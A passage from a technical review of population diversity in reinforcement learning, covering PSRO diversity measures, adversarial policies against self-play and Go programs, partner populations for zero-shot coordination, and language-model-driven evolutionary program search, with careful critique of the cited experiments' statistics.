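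A policy can therefore earn this reward by losing on purpose. Yao and colleagues raise this as an objection to payoff-based diversity in general. In practice, the developer adds this reward to a reward for winning, so the relative weight of the two matters.

Response diversity also uses payoffs, but it measures how far the new policy's payoffs are from the nearest mixture of existing policies' payoffs. Its designers combined it with behavioral diversity, which uses the occupancy measures described earlier. Behavioral diversity compares the new policy only with the current equilibrium mixture, so a policy can score well on it by copying a member of the population that the equilibrium doesn't use.

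### When more varied payoffs don't help

Yao and colleagues' main objection is that a population with a larger set of possible payoffs can be *more* exploitable than one with a smaller set. Their example is a version of rock-paper-scissors in which one player also has a stronger form of each move, called super rock, super paper and super scissors. The player's population already contains the first three strategies in the table, and the last two are candidates to join it.

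| Strategy | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Super rock | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Super paper | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Candidate: super scissors | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Candidate: half rock, half super rock | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |

The opponent's population contains rock, paper and an even mixture of the two, but not scissors. Against these opponents, super scissors has the same payoffs as ordinary scissors, so a payoff-based measure counts it as a duplicate. No mixture of the existing strategies can produce the half-and-half candidate's payoffs, so that candidate scores higher on the measure.

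The answer changes if the opponent can play scissors. The original population can then guarantee an average payoff of 0.2 against any opponent by playing scissors 40% of the time, super rock 40% and super paper 20%. Adding super scissors raises the guarantee to ⅓. Adding the half-and-half candidate leaves it at 0.2, because super rock does at least as well as that candidate against every move.

Choosing the wrong candidate wastes a training run, which takes a lot of compute when each new member is a large neural network. It does not make the population worse than before, since the mixture can give a useless member zero weight.

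Policy space diversity measures actions instead of payoffs. The new policy π maximizes

*u*(π, σ) + λ min E[KL(π(*s*) ‖ π′(*s*))]

σ is the opponent's equilibrium mixture, and the minimum is taken over every mixture π′ of existing policies. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of action probabilities differ, and it is averaged over the situations *s* that the new policy encounters. Super scissors would now count as new because it is a different action, even though it has the same payoffs against known opponents.

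Enlarging the set of available mixtures can't make the population more exploitable, but enlarging the set of payoffs might. If training to enlarge the set of mixtures can't expand it any further, the population contains an equilibrium.

Policy space diversity keeps a useful strategy from being mistaken for a duplicate, but these guarantees don't ensure that each addition is useful. The half-and-half candidate also enlarges the set of mixtures, because ordinary rock wasn't in the population, so the diversity term alone would reward it too, even though it doesn't improve the guaranteed payoff.

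The method reduced exploitability more than the alternatives on a simplified poker game and a small version of the bidding card game Goofspiel. On a larger version, it won 62% of games on average against three other PSRO methods. This result is less informative than the exploitability results, because a win rate against three opponents is weak evidence of how the method would do against a fourth. Yao and colleagues compared their method with the determinantal and combined behavioral-response methods only on simple one-move games. The determinantal method didn't scale to reinforcement learning, and code for the other wasn't available for complex games.

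### Choosing members by what they add

Zhang and colleagues' method, Global PSRO, selects directly for low population exploitability. It trains several candidates against different mixtures of the population. For each candidate, it trains an opponent to estimate how exploitable the population would be if that candidate joined. It adds the candidate with the lowest estimate, along with that candidate's opponent. To limit computation, one shared network represents all the candidates and another represents all the opponents trained for the estimates.

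On 13-card Goofspiel, the researchers gave every method 153.6 million steps and ran each four times. Global PSRO's estimated population exploitability was 0.046. Ordinary PSRO scored between 0.178 and 0.366, depending on how it chose its mixture of opponents. Policy space diversity improved the result under three of the four rules for choosing the mixture, with a best score of 0.149. Under the fourth, the usual equilibrium rule, it scored 0.211, compared with 0.193 without the diversity term, but that difference is well within the variation between runs.

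Variety was still useful for producing candidates. Performance dropped most when Global PSRO generated only one candidate or chose among several at random. Adding a diversity reward to the candidates' training clearly helped in the simplified poker game but had small or inconsistent effects elsewhere. In the smallest game tested, choosing by population exploitability did no better than ordinary PSRO, because a small population already covers most of the game.

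The calculation relies on one player's loss being the other's gain. Zhang and colleagues leave other kinds of games to future work, so the method doesn't directly apply to cooperative partners or to language models that set each other problems.

### Training against more opponents

An opponent can beat a self-play agent without playing well. In 2020, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained attackers, called adversarial policies, against simulated robots that had learned by self-play. In a game where the attacker had to block the other robot's path, it learned to fall over and curl into a ball, which made the other robot lose its balance. Retraining the victim against this attacker protected it from the same attacker but not from a newly trained one.

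In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) tested whether training against a population would give broader protection. They alternated between training one main agent against *n* opponents and training each opponent against the main agent. They then froze the main agent and trained new attackers to beat it.

In Laser Tag, two agents move around a grid and score by tagging each other with a beam. The victims trained for 25 million steps. Attackers needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to outperform victims trained by self-play, and almost twice as many to outperform victims trained against 80 opponents. Attackers generally needed more steps when victims had trained against larger populations, although the results were noisy and the gains shrank as populations grew.

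This protection was temporary. Attackers that kept training eventually beat the population-trained victims on average, while their average performance against self-play victims got worse with further training. Training with 80 opponents also took 81 times the compute of self-play, because each opponent trained for as long as the main agent.

In the other game, Simple Push, one agent has to work out from its opponent's movements which of two landmarks is the target. Attacks succeeded only after Czempin and Gleave added a channel for meaningless messages, which an ideal player would ignore. Training against two opponents then gave about as much protection as training against 16. Czempin and Gleave suspect that two were enough because the game has only a few broad strategies. Attackers had to train at least as long as the victim to outperform it, and training twice as long produced only a weak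 attack.

The experiment shows that more opponents can make an agent harder to exploit, but not that diversity is the reason. The opponents differed only in their random seeds, and the study didn't measure how differently they behaved. Different seeds can still produce similar behavior, as in the RePPO experiments described earlier, where 32 robots with different seeds learned almost the same gait. Czempin and Gleave ask whether fewer opponents would be enough if training made them as different as possible, but they didn't test this.

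They also describe a 2021 defense for self-driving cars, which trained a driving policy alongside an ensemble of adversarial vehicles that tried to cause avoidable collisions. The designers penalized the policy for moving too far from the original, because a car that always prepares for hostile drivers might do badly among ordinary ones. An equilibrium strategy in a zero-sum game doesn't have this problem.

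### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

The robots in Gleave's experiments were not especially skilled, so their weaknesses might have disappeared with better training. Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), using KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. They trained an adversary against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with earlier, weaker versions and moving to stronger ones as the adversary improved. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't inspect its weights.

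The adversary used less than 14% of KataGo's training compute and won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe, and then captures the whole ring. More search helps only partly, since the adversary still won 72% of games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move.

KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. This rock-paper-scissors cycle includes one of the strongest Go players in the world, so self-play doesn't prepare a program for every weak opponent. Some researchers had expected Go to become nearly transitive at high levels of skill, and that may hold among conventional strong players.

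Separately trained Go programs share this weakness, and human experts have learned the strategy and used it to beat several of them. Running self-play many times from different seeds might therefore produce a population of agents that all lose to the same strategy.

### Go defenses and their untested alternative

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) examined three defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. KataGo's developer had begun adding hand-written positions from the ring attack to the program's training games. Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which an adversary and the defended program took turns training against each other. They also trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the original type was causing the weakness.

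They then trained new adversaries against each defended program. The amount of search is the number of positions the defended program examined per move.

| Defense | Search | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions (December 2023 version) | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-written positions (May 2024 version) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
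| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 81% and 42% win rates against the nine-round defense come from different adversaries. The first used less than 5% as much training compute as the defended program, but it won only 4% of games when that program examined 4,096 positions per move. The second used 26% as much training compute as the defended program.

Both kinds of training protected KataGo against attacks it had already faced. The program from the final round beat all eight earlier adversaries in the series, usually with ease, but lost to new variations of the same ring attack. Human players find all the variations about equally easy to defend against.

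The nine rounds gave the defender many adversaries but little variety. Each adversary started from the weights of the previous one, so all belonged to one lineage, and all used a ring attack. Finding attacks also took 18 times as much compute as learning to defend against them, which limited how many attacks the defender could train against.

Tseng and colleagues identify a lack of diversity in training as one of the main gaps and suspect that self-play explores too little when the only opponent is an identical copy. They suggest PSRO and other population methods as promising alternatives but didn't test any. Their results therefore show that training against a single lineage of attackers didn't protect this program, but they don't show whether a more varied set would have. A fair test would train one program against a single lineage and another against a varied set at equal compute, measure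 how differently the attackers play, and then train new adversaries against both programs.

Such a test would need a source of varied attacks that takes less compute. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one possibility, MADRID, which uses a quality-diversity search to find situations in which trained agents fail. It doesn't require training an attacker, and it works with any type of agent. But it searches for situations rather than opponents, so it wouldn't by itself show how a weak player could steer a strong one into those situations.

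## Cooperative training: diverse partners and unfamiliar teammates

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy protects a player against every opponent. In a cooperative game, an equilibrium strategy can still fail with an unfamiliar teammate, because many cooperative tasks have several conventions that work equally well but are incompatible. For example, traffic flows safely if everyone drives on the left or everyone drives on the right, but two drivers following different rules could crash.

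Zero-shot coordination means working with a partner the agent has never trained with. Agents trained by self-play are often bad at it. One reason, according to Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, is that two teammates who have found a working convention gain nothing by leaving it, whereas a competitive opponent keeps exploiting the learner's weaknesses and so forces it into new situations. Another reason, according to Lupu, Cui and colleagues (2021) in *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination*, is that a self-play agent learns to perform well only in the situations its own play produces, and a stranger's play leads to different ones.

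The usual remedy has two stages. The developer first builds a population of *K* partners and freezes them. A new agent, the cooperator, then trains with all of them to maximize its average reward:

(1/*K*) Σ J(π, πₖ)

where J(π, πₖ) is the expected team reward when cooperator π plays with partner πₖ. Competitive leagues also train agents against a varied population, but there the other agents are trying to win.

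Fictitious co-play, which DJ Strouse and colleagues introduced in 2021, is the standard way to build the population. It trains agents through self-play from several random seeds and keeps checkpoints from early, middle and late in each run. Using different seeds is supposed to produce agents with different conventions, while the early checkpoints serve as less skilled partners.

Other methods reward partners for being different. Maximum entropy population training rewards unpredictability in the population's average policy, so partners can get part of the bonus by acting randomly. CoMeDi trains partners one at a time and rewards each for playing well with itself but badly with the most compatible earlier partner. A partner could exploit this reward by sabotaging any game with a stranger. To prevent sabotage, CoMeDi starts some games with the new and earlier partners playing together, then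 has the new partner take over both roles and rewards it for the team's score after the switch.

### Five runs with four landmarks

Fictitious co-play relies on chance to produce different conventions. The meeting-point game from *PopGen*, in which two partners must choose the same one of four landmarks, gives some idea of how well this works. There were five sets of four self-play policies. Going by each policy's most frequent choice, one set covered all four landmarks, three sets covered three each, and in the remaining set, mentioned earlier, every policy chose west.

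Random choices would overlap about as much as these seeds did, though the researchers attribute the repeats to the lack of anything in self-play that keeps seeds apart. Four choices made uniformly at random cover all four landmarks with probability 4!/4⁴, or 9.4%, and are all the same with probability 4/4⁴, or 1.6%. Among five sets of four, the chance that at least one covers all the landmarks is 39%, and the chance that at least one has four identical choices is 7.6%. The twenty policies together split into 7 for west, 6 for south, 4 for east and 3 for north, which is also unremarkable for random choices.

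Five runs are enough to show that four seeds can't be relied on to find four conventions, but too few to show whether self-play makes seeds agree more often than chance would. Either way, a developer relying on seeds alone would need many more than four. Even if each policy were equally likely to choose any of the four landmarks, it would take 16 policies to have a 95% chance of covering them all, and more if some conventions are rarer than others.

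### Partners written as programs

*PopGen*, published in October 2026, uses a language model to choose the partners' behavior. The model writes twice as many descriptions of playing styles as the developer needs, then merges them into the best set in response to a second request. It writes a short program for each style. It then checks recordings of the program's play against the description, and a separate adviser model suggests corrections, for up to five attempts.

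The finished programs matched their descriptions in 66% of new test episodes, compared with 43% when the language model instead wrote a reward function and reinforcement learning trained the partner. Writing a program took about 8 seconds, compared with 48 minutes to train a partner.

The researchers tested cooperators in four games, each with four scripted partners that no cooperator had trained with. Three were the meeting-point game, a foraging game in which some food takes two agents to lift, and a hunting game in which agents can catch rabbits alone or more valuable stags together. The fourth was Overcooked, a simplified video game in which two chefs fetch onions, cook soup and serve it. The table gives the average team reward over five runs.

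| Partners used in training | Meeting point | Foraging | Hunting | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopGen | 1.70 | 0.87 | 1.59 | 121 |
| CoMeDi | 1.56 | 0.59 | 1.02 | 86 |
| Maximum entropy | 1.45 | 0.72 | 1.30 | 34 |
| Self-play, final checkpoints | 1.01 | 0.81 | 1.21 | 63 |
| Fictitious co-play | 0.93 | 0.80 | 1.27 | 41 |

The PopGen cooperator had the highest average reward, or tied for it, with 14 of the 16 partners. Its lead in average Overcooked reward depends on a single partner that loads and starts the pot but never serves. With that partner, the PopGen cooperator earned 341 and CoMeDi's earned 81. With the two partners that only serve, CoMeDi's cooperator earned 141 and 112, while PopGen's earned 53 with each.

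Some of the rival populations were also poor. In Overcooked, serving soup made up 0% of the recorded actions of all twenty self-play policies, so a cooperator trained with them had little chance to learn how to help a partner who serves. The test may also favor PopGen because its training partners and the test partners are both simple scripts. The researchers acknowledge that the method still needs to be tested with people.

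They also varied the number of distinct partners in Overcooked from one to eight, filling the remaining places in a pool of eight with copies so that the training budget stayed the same. With one or two distinct partners, every cooperator failed completely with at least one test partner. With three or more, the average reward with the worst test partner rose to as much as 39. Adding the fourth partner raised the average reward by 34%, and after that the gains leveled off.

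Four is unlikely to be the right pool size for other games. The test partners in Overcooked either load the pot or serve, so a small pool can cover both roles. Hui, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* that earlier methods focused on diversity in small populations because computing resources were limited, and so missed gains from larger ones. Larger populations could well help in a game with dozens of conventions.

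### A more diverse population with worse results

Quality-diversity search looks systematically for different behaviors, so it should be a good source of training partners if variety among them helps. Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind, and Zero-Shot Coordination*, published in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026*. They extended CMA-MAE, the archive method described earlier, to search for pairs of Overcooked chefs. The descriptor was how often the agents picked up onions, picked up dishes and put ingredients in the pot.

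They then trained a cooperator with this population and other cooperators with four existing populations, which came from fictitious co-play, maximum entropy training, TrajeDi and HSP. TrajeDi, the method from Lupu and colleagues' paper, rewards partners for producing different sequences of states and actions. HSP gives each partner random preferences over sub-tasks, so one may favor fetching onions and another serving. The table gives averages over six kitchen layouts. The last column is the score with unseen partners, as a share of a reference score.

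| Population | Spread of sub-tasks | Spread of skill | Reward lost after partner swap | Score with new partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSP | 8.61 | 14.32 | 32.81 | 0.51 |
| Maximum entropy | 6.65 | 16.97 | 9.82 | 0.47 |
| TrajeDi | 7.24 | 16.24 | 6.59 | 0.46 |
| Fictitious co-play | 7.46 | 16.36 | 11.84 | 0.38 |
| Quality-diversity | 10.34 | 4.77 | −8.55 | 0.24 |

The quality-diversity population varied most in the sub-tasks its members performed, but its cooperator did worst. Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues suggest that a cooperator's performance depends on whether it learns to model its partner by inferring from the partner's actions what the partner will do next. They measured this by replacing the partner halfway through a game. A cooperator that has adapted to the first partner should do worse after the swap than if that partner had stayed.

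The score with new partners had a rank correlation of 0.7 with the loss after a swap and −0.4 with the spread of sub-tasks. But with only five populations, a random ordering would give a correlation of at least 0.7 about 12% of the time. Without the quality-diversity population, the correlations become 0.4 and 0.2, which hardly favors one explanation over the other.

The swap test also measures more than partner modeling. A cooperator that earns little reward can lose only a little, so better cooperators can show larger losses for that reason alone. The negative figure means that swapping partners helped the quality-diversity cooperator. That could happen if a chef who serves replaces one who loads the pot, even if the cooperator ignores both.

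Other differences between the populations could explain the poor result:

- The quality-diversity population had by far the smallest spread of skill, so its cooperator saw few clumsy partners.
- The search changed only the last layer of one pre-trained agent's network. All its partners therefore belonged to one lineage and may have shared habits that the descriptor didn't measure.
- The unseen test partners came from much the same recipe as HSP's partners, which may be part of the reason HSP did best.

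The experiment is good evidence against choosing a partner population by its diversity score alone. It doesn't show that diversity is harmful, because skill, ancestry and resemblance to the test partners also changed. A cleaner test would keep the partners the same and change only how much the cooperator learns about them. In *Diversifying Training Pool Predictability for Zero-shot Coordination*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues focus instead on the population, considering how predictable the training partners are.

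### Changing the kitchen instead of the partner

Jha and colleagues dropped the population. Their method, cross-environment cooperation (CEC), trains a single agent by self-play in a new environment every episode. An agent that always sees the same kitchen can memorize a routine, such as walking to the third cell and pressing a button. If the kitchen keeps changing, the agent has to learn what the task requires and watch where its partner is.

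They first tried this in a small grid game, where two agents earn reward by standing on different goal squares. Agents trained by self-play in a fixed grid settle on a rule such as "red goes up, blue goes down" and fail with a partner that learned the opposite. CEC varied the positions of the agents and goals during training and never included the test grid. Its agents scored 0.931 with unfamiliar partners on that grid; a perfect player would score 0.955.

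For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues built a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ kitchens, and trained every method for 3 billion steps. They excluded the five standard kitchens from CEC's training, while the other methods trained on the same kitchen they were tested in. CEC still had the best average score when agents from different seeds played together. In 100 new kitchens, fictitious co-play and E3T (a strong self-play method) scored zero.

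Results with people were more mixed. Eighty participants played in two of the standard kitchens. CEC earned more than fictitious co-play but less than E3T, which makes the partner act partly at random during training and learns to predict the partner's actions. Participants still rated CEC more highly as a partner, and it got in their way less often. Training CEC for another 100 million steps in one kitchen improved its play there with unfamiliar agents but worsened its play in new kitchens.

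Behavioral collapse can look like good coordination when agents are scored with partners from other seeds. If every seed learned to walk clockwise around the counter, the agents would work well together but fail with a partner who walks the other way. Jha and colleagues checked for this by also pairing agents from different training methods, and CEC still performed well.

The next step is to vary both partners and environments. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) note that Jha and colleagues had tried this with standard models without good results. Their method, CECP, trains six partners by self-play across many kitchens and saves early, middle and late checkpoints of each. A cooperator then trains with these partners, also across many kitchens, and learns to predict the next state of the game, which it can do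 well only by anticipating what its partner will do.

In a foraging game with new goal locations and new partners, CEC scored about half as much as CECP. CEC had done well in new locations with familiar partners, so changing the environment hadn't stopped its agents from forming private conventions. In Overcooked, 73 people each played one game with an agent from each of six methods. CECP scored significantly higher than the other five, and participants rated it the most adaptable. E3T, which had scored highest with people in the earlier study, was not among the six. CECP also has to train its partners first, which takes several times the computation needed to train a single CEC agent.

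When Zhang and colleagues removed the prediction task, agents from different seeds coordinated clearly worse. This result supports Hedayatian and colleagues' explanation better than the swap test does, because the researchers changed what the cooperator learned without changing its partners. The full cooperator also adjusted to its partner's skill. In one situation, it put its onion in the nearest pot if its partner was well trained, since that partner could be expected to finish filling the pot. If its partner was poorly trained, it walked to a pot that needed only one more onion.

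CECP did this with partners that were no more varied than usual. Its population scored 0.299 on a measure of how much partners' action probabilities differ in the same situations, compared with 0.309 for fictitious co-play and 0.429 for CoMeDi. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of partner diversity either, since CECP's cooperator also trained in far more kitchens than CoMeDi's.

### When a mixed team can beat a uniform one

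A varied set of training partners is different from a varied *team*, whose members divide the work. In *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025) proved when dividing the work can increase the team's reward. In their model, every agent splits one unit of effort among several tasks. An inner function turns the agents' efforts on a task into that task's score, and an outer function combines the task scores into the team's reward. In a uniform team, all agents split their effort the same way.

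For many common rewards, whether a mixed team can outperform a uniform one depends on convexity. Suppose each agent's effort *r* adds *g*(*r*) to a task's score. If *g* is strictly convex, doubling the effort more than doubles the contribution, so agents contribute more by concentrating their effort. A mixed team can then do strictly better than any uniform one, as long as the outer function, which combines the task scores, always rises with each score and the best uniform plan doesn't put everyone on a single task. If *g* is concave, a mixed team can never do better.

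Suppose a team has two agents and two tasks, and its reward is the sum of the square roots of the task scores. The square root gives diminishing returns on each task, so the team should do some of both. The table compares the best uniform team with two specialists who each take one task.

| Contribution *g*(*r*) | Shape | Best uniform team | Two specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r*² | Convex | 1.41 | 2 |
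| *r* | Straight line | 2 | 2 |
| √*r* | Concave | 2.38 | 2 |

In the first row, two agents that each split their effort evenly contribute ¼ apiece to each task, so each task scores ½ and the reward is 2 × √½ = 1.41. Two specialists score 1 on each task and earn 2.

The exception about putting everyone on one task also matters because, if the team's reward were the plain sum of the task scores with *g*(*r*) = *r*², two agents working on the same task would earn 1 + 1 = 2, the same as two specialists. A convex *g* rewards concentration, but something else in the reward has to favor covering both tasks.

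Amir and colleagues trained agents on rewards of these kinds. The advantage of mixed teams matched the theory in simple allocation games, and the theory also predicted which rewards would favor mixed teams in a navigation task and a game of tag. Agents could divide the work even when they shared one network, if they could see each other well enough.

The theorem compares the best possible teams and doesn't cover unfamiliar partners, but it can help a developer decide which partners to include in training. If specialization helps the team, good partners are likely to be specialists, and the cooperator has to practice with each kind so that it can take the role the partner leaves open. Otherwise, partners are more likely to differ in conventions, such as which way they walk around the counter.

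### What to check before adding partners

Another partner is useful only if it requires something of the cooperator that the existing ones don't. Before enlarging the population, a developer should check the following:

1. *Do the current partners already repeat each other?* The developer can pair every partner with every other. If two partners do as well together as each does with a copy of itself, they probably share a convention.
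2. *Can the partners do the task?* Every partner, including the specialists, should be able to finish the task with at least one suitable teammate. The population also needs some less skilled partners if the cooperator will meet beginners.
3. *Does the cooperator respond to its partner?* If it does the same thing with a partner who loads the pot and one who serves, it may need memory or a prediction task more than it needs new partners.
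4. *Does it fail in a slightly different environment?* If so, varying the environment is probably a better use of computation.
5. *Which partner does it do worst with?* An average can hide complete failure with one kind of partner, and that failure indicates what kind to add next.

The test partners should come from a different source than the training partners. If people will use the system, some of the test partners have to be people.

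## Evolving programs with language models

In *PopGen*, a language model wrote each partner from a description. In evolutionary program search, the language model instead mutates existing programs. The search picks a parent program from its store, often with a few others as inspiration, and prompts the model with their code and scores to write a better version. An evaluator then scores the edited or rewritten program, and the search either stores or discards it.

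A common test problem is to place 26 circles in a square of side 1, without overlaps, to make the sum of their radii as large as possible. Each program outputs the circles' positions and radii, and the evaluator checks for overlaps and adds up the radii.

Random changes to code usually break it, whereas code edited by a language model often still runs, and a single edit can replace the whole algorithm. But language models tend to produce familiar solutions, so a population of programs can lose variety through mutation as well as selection.

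### Islands, parents and near-duplicates

Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) established the approach, and its AlphaEvolve (2025) extended it to open mathematical problems and to the software that runs data centers. AlphaEvolve's code is not public, so researchers usually use OpenEvolve, an open-source version by Asankhaya Sharma, instead. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenEvolve as combining a MAP-Elites archive with several islands that occasionally exchange programs.

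In FunSearch, programs move between islands only through periodic resets, which erase the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restart each from the best program on a surviving island. This rescues stuck islands but removes half of the separate lineages each time. If ten islands were ranked purely by chance, all ten would descend from a single island after about 11 resets on average. Real differences in score would speed this up.

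*ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025), an open-source system from the company Sakana AI, lets programs migrate between islands. It bars each island's best program from migrating to keep the islands distinct. That program's close relatives can still migrate, so one lineage can spread to every island.

ShinkaEvolve also discourages the search from using the same parent over and over. One of its sampling rules gives program *i* a weight of

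σ(λ(*Fᵢ* − median)) × 1/(1 + *Nᵢ*)

where *Fᵢ* is the program's fitness, *Nᵢ* is the number of offspring it already has, λ sets the selection pressure, and σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals ½ at the median. Suppose the best program is far above the median and has nine offspring, while a median program has none. Their weights are about 1 × 1/10 = 0.1 and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the median program is five times as likely to be the next parent.

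Before running a new program, ShinkaEvolve compares the program's code with that of the others on its island, using an embedding model that turns code into a list of numbers. If the similarity to any of them exceeds a threshold such as 0.95, a language model judges whether the new program is meaningfully different. This saves evaluations, but the same algorithm written in a different style can fall below the threshold, in which case the language model never checks it.

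*TurboEvolve* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a system built on OpenEvolve, asks the model for several distinct programs in each mutation call. It starts with five, asks for two more if three calls in a row fail to improve the archive, and asks for two fewer if all three succeed. The paper reports better results than the comparison systems for the same API cost.

### Evidence that the machinery pays

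LEVI, a program-search system, relies on a varied archive so that it can use cheaper models. Before the search starts, a language model writes several seed programs and is instructed to use a new algorithm for each one. The archive sorts programs by features of their code, such as the number of loops and branches, and sometimes by their scores on individual tests.

In *LEVI*, Tanveer (2026) tested this system on two tasks with parts of it removed. Transaction scheduling means ordering database operations so that they delay each other as little as possible. Spot scheduling means finishing a job on time using cheap cloud computers that can become unavailable at any moment. The weaker descriptors, code length and OpenEvolve's default diversity feature, replaced six features of code structure. The table gives the average final score over three runs.

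| Version | Transaction scheduling | Spot scheduling |
|---|---|---|
| Full LEVI | 68.3 | 50.2 |
| Weaker descriptors | 68.0 | 45.2 |
| No diverse seeds | 62.8 | 42.3 |

On transaction scheduling, every program in the final archives belonged to one broad family of greedy algorithms, whichever descriptors were used. With no other families to preserve, better descriptors made almost no difference to the score.

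On spot scheduling, Tanveer reports that weaker descriptors concentrated the archive in fewer families and lowered the best program's score from 50.7 to 49.3. The drop in scores is clearer than the loss of families. Tanveer sorted the programs into five families by code similarity. The largest family held 50% of the archive with the full system and only 42% with weaker descriptors. The effective number of families, calculated in the same way as the effective number of lineages, was 3.3 with the full system and 3.1 with weaker descriptors. The average distance between programs' embeddings supports the reported loss somewhat better, since it was smallest with weaker descriptors.

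The version without diverse seeds had the most varied archive by both measures, with 4.1 effective families, but the lowest scores. This version also omitted the step that fits the archive's cells to the seeds, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the diverse seeds.

Three runs per version are also very few. On spot scheduling, every run of the full system beat every run with weaker descriptors, but the closest two runs scored 49.6 and 49.3. If two versions are equally good, every run of one will still beat every run of the other 10% of the time.

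On a third task, balancing the load between processors, all three runs with a small model alone stopped at a score of 57.2, with programs of the same structure. LEVI averaged 63.9 when it periodically showed a larger model good programs from different parts of the archive and asked it to write one unlike any of them. Using the larger model for ordinary edits gave 60.5. Part of the improvement seems to come from asking for a new approach, though the runs' scores overlapped.

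### Different models as mutation operators

Using several language models can also vary the mutations. *DEI* (Donaghy and Rastogi, 2026) tested this on Core War, a game in which programs try to crash each other inside a simulated computer memory. Four searches ran in parallel and shared their best programs after each round. They used either four copies of one model or four different models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The descriptors were the share of memory a program touched and the product of its length and average survival time. Every condition used about 250 model calls per round.

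| Search | Coverage | QD-score |
|---|---|---|
| One search, one model | 63.0% | 20.5 |
| Four searches, identical models | 59.0% | 29.9 |
| Four searches, different models | 80.6% | 45.9 |

By these numbers, the different models led on both measures, but according to the caption of one of the paper's graphs, identical models had the highest QD-score and different models led only on coverage. The coverage result is therefore more reliable. QD-score is also harder to compare across the searches because a program's fitness depends on its opponents, and each search collected different opponents as it ran.

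Four copies of one model covered no more than a single search did, so parallel searches alone didn't widen the archive. It is less clear that using different models made the programs stronger. The best programs from Claude Haiku 4.5's search won or drew 70% of matchups with different models as partners and 54% with copies of itself, playing against human-written opponents that the search had never used. But the different models included the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose programs entered Haiku's archive and may explain the gain. Sonnet's figure rose only from 82.5% to 85%, well within the variation between runs.

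### Simple searches that do as well

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve with two methods that have no archive, islands or selection by fitness. Independent sampling gives the model the same prompt repeatedly and keeps the best program. Conditioned sampling works in generations. Each prompt includes three programs, with their scores, chosen at random from those that ran successfully in the previous generation. After ten generations, the method starts again from scratch.

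The comparison used nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, with a budget of $20 per method on each problem. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and conditioned sampling did so on six. All three methods tied on two problems, so conditioned sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on four and lost to it on three. This is good evidence that the simple method is competitive with ShinkaEvolve, but not that it is better.

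Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem because of the cost. Its circle packing run found the best packing, but when they repeated the search with the same kind of prompt, only one of three runs found it. One unlucky run could therefore have changed the count.

Results were similar on other tasks. With 50 programs per method, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming-contest problems. Conditioned sampling beat AIDE, a system built for machine-learning competitions, in six of ten such competitions.

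These results don't show that variety is useless, because neither method applies the selection pressure that islands and archives are meant to offset. Independent sampling generates each program without reference to the others, and conditioned sampling picks its examples at random and restarts regularly.

Hill Sampling is a more direct challenge because it keeps only one program. In each round, the model writes 64 or 512 edits of the current program, and the best edit replaces that program if it scores at least as well. The search follows a single lineage, and all its variety comes from randomness in the model's output. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) tests the method on three problems and, in reply to Gideoni and colleagues, reports that their simple methods did worse on all three.

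They didn't rerun those methods, but the published scores allow a rough check. Higher scores are better except on the overlap problem, where a program looks for a function that overlaps as little as possible with shifted copies of its complement. In the sets problem, the program looks for a set of whole numbers with many distinct differences but few distinct sums.

| Method | Circle packing | Minimum overlap | Sets |
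|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 2.632 | 0.3811 | 1.1237 |
| Conditioned sampling | 2.63590 | 0.3812 | 1.1178 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 2.63598 | 0.3810 | 1.1095 |
| Hill Sampling | 2.63598 | 0.3809 | 1.1095 |
| AlphaEvolve | 2.63586 | 0.3809 | 1.1584 |

Hill Sampling does better than both simple methods on the first two problems but worse on the third. The models and budgets also differed, so we can't tell from the table which method is best.

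Beck and colleagues provide more useful evidence by adding diversity mechanisms to Hill Sampling on the overlap problem. They tried editing several top programs, adding random or deliberately dissimilar ones, and dividing the search into 64 groups that merged after four steps. All of these lowered the score. But they chose this problem because it needed the fewest rounds of improvement. A short search leaves little time for intermediate programs to lead to better ones, and four steps is a short time to keep groups separate.

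Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*. A harness is the code around the model that stores programs and chooses parents. They started from a search that edits only the best program, much like Hill Sampling, and added OpenEvolve's parts one at a time. They tested 30 harnesses in all on 12 combinations of model and problem, using more than 3.1 million model outputs.

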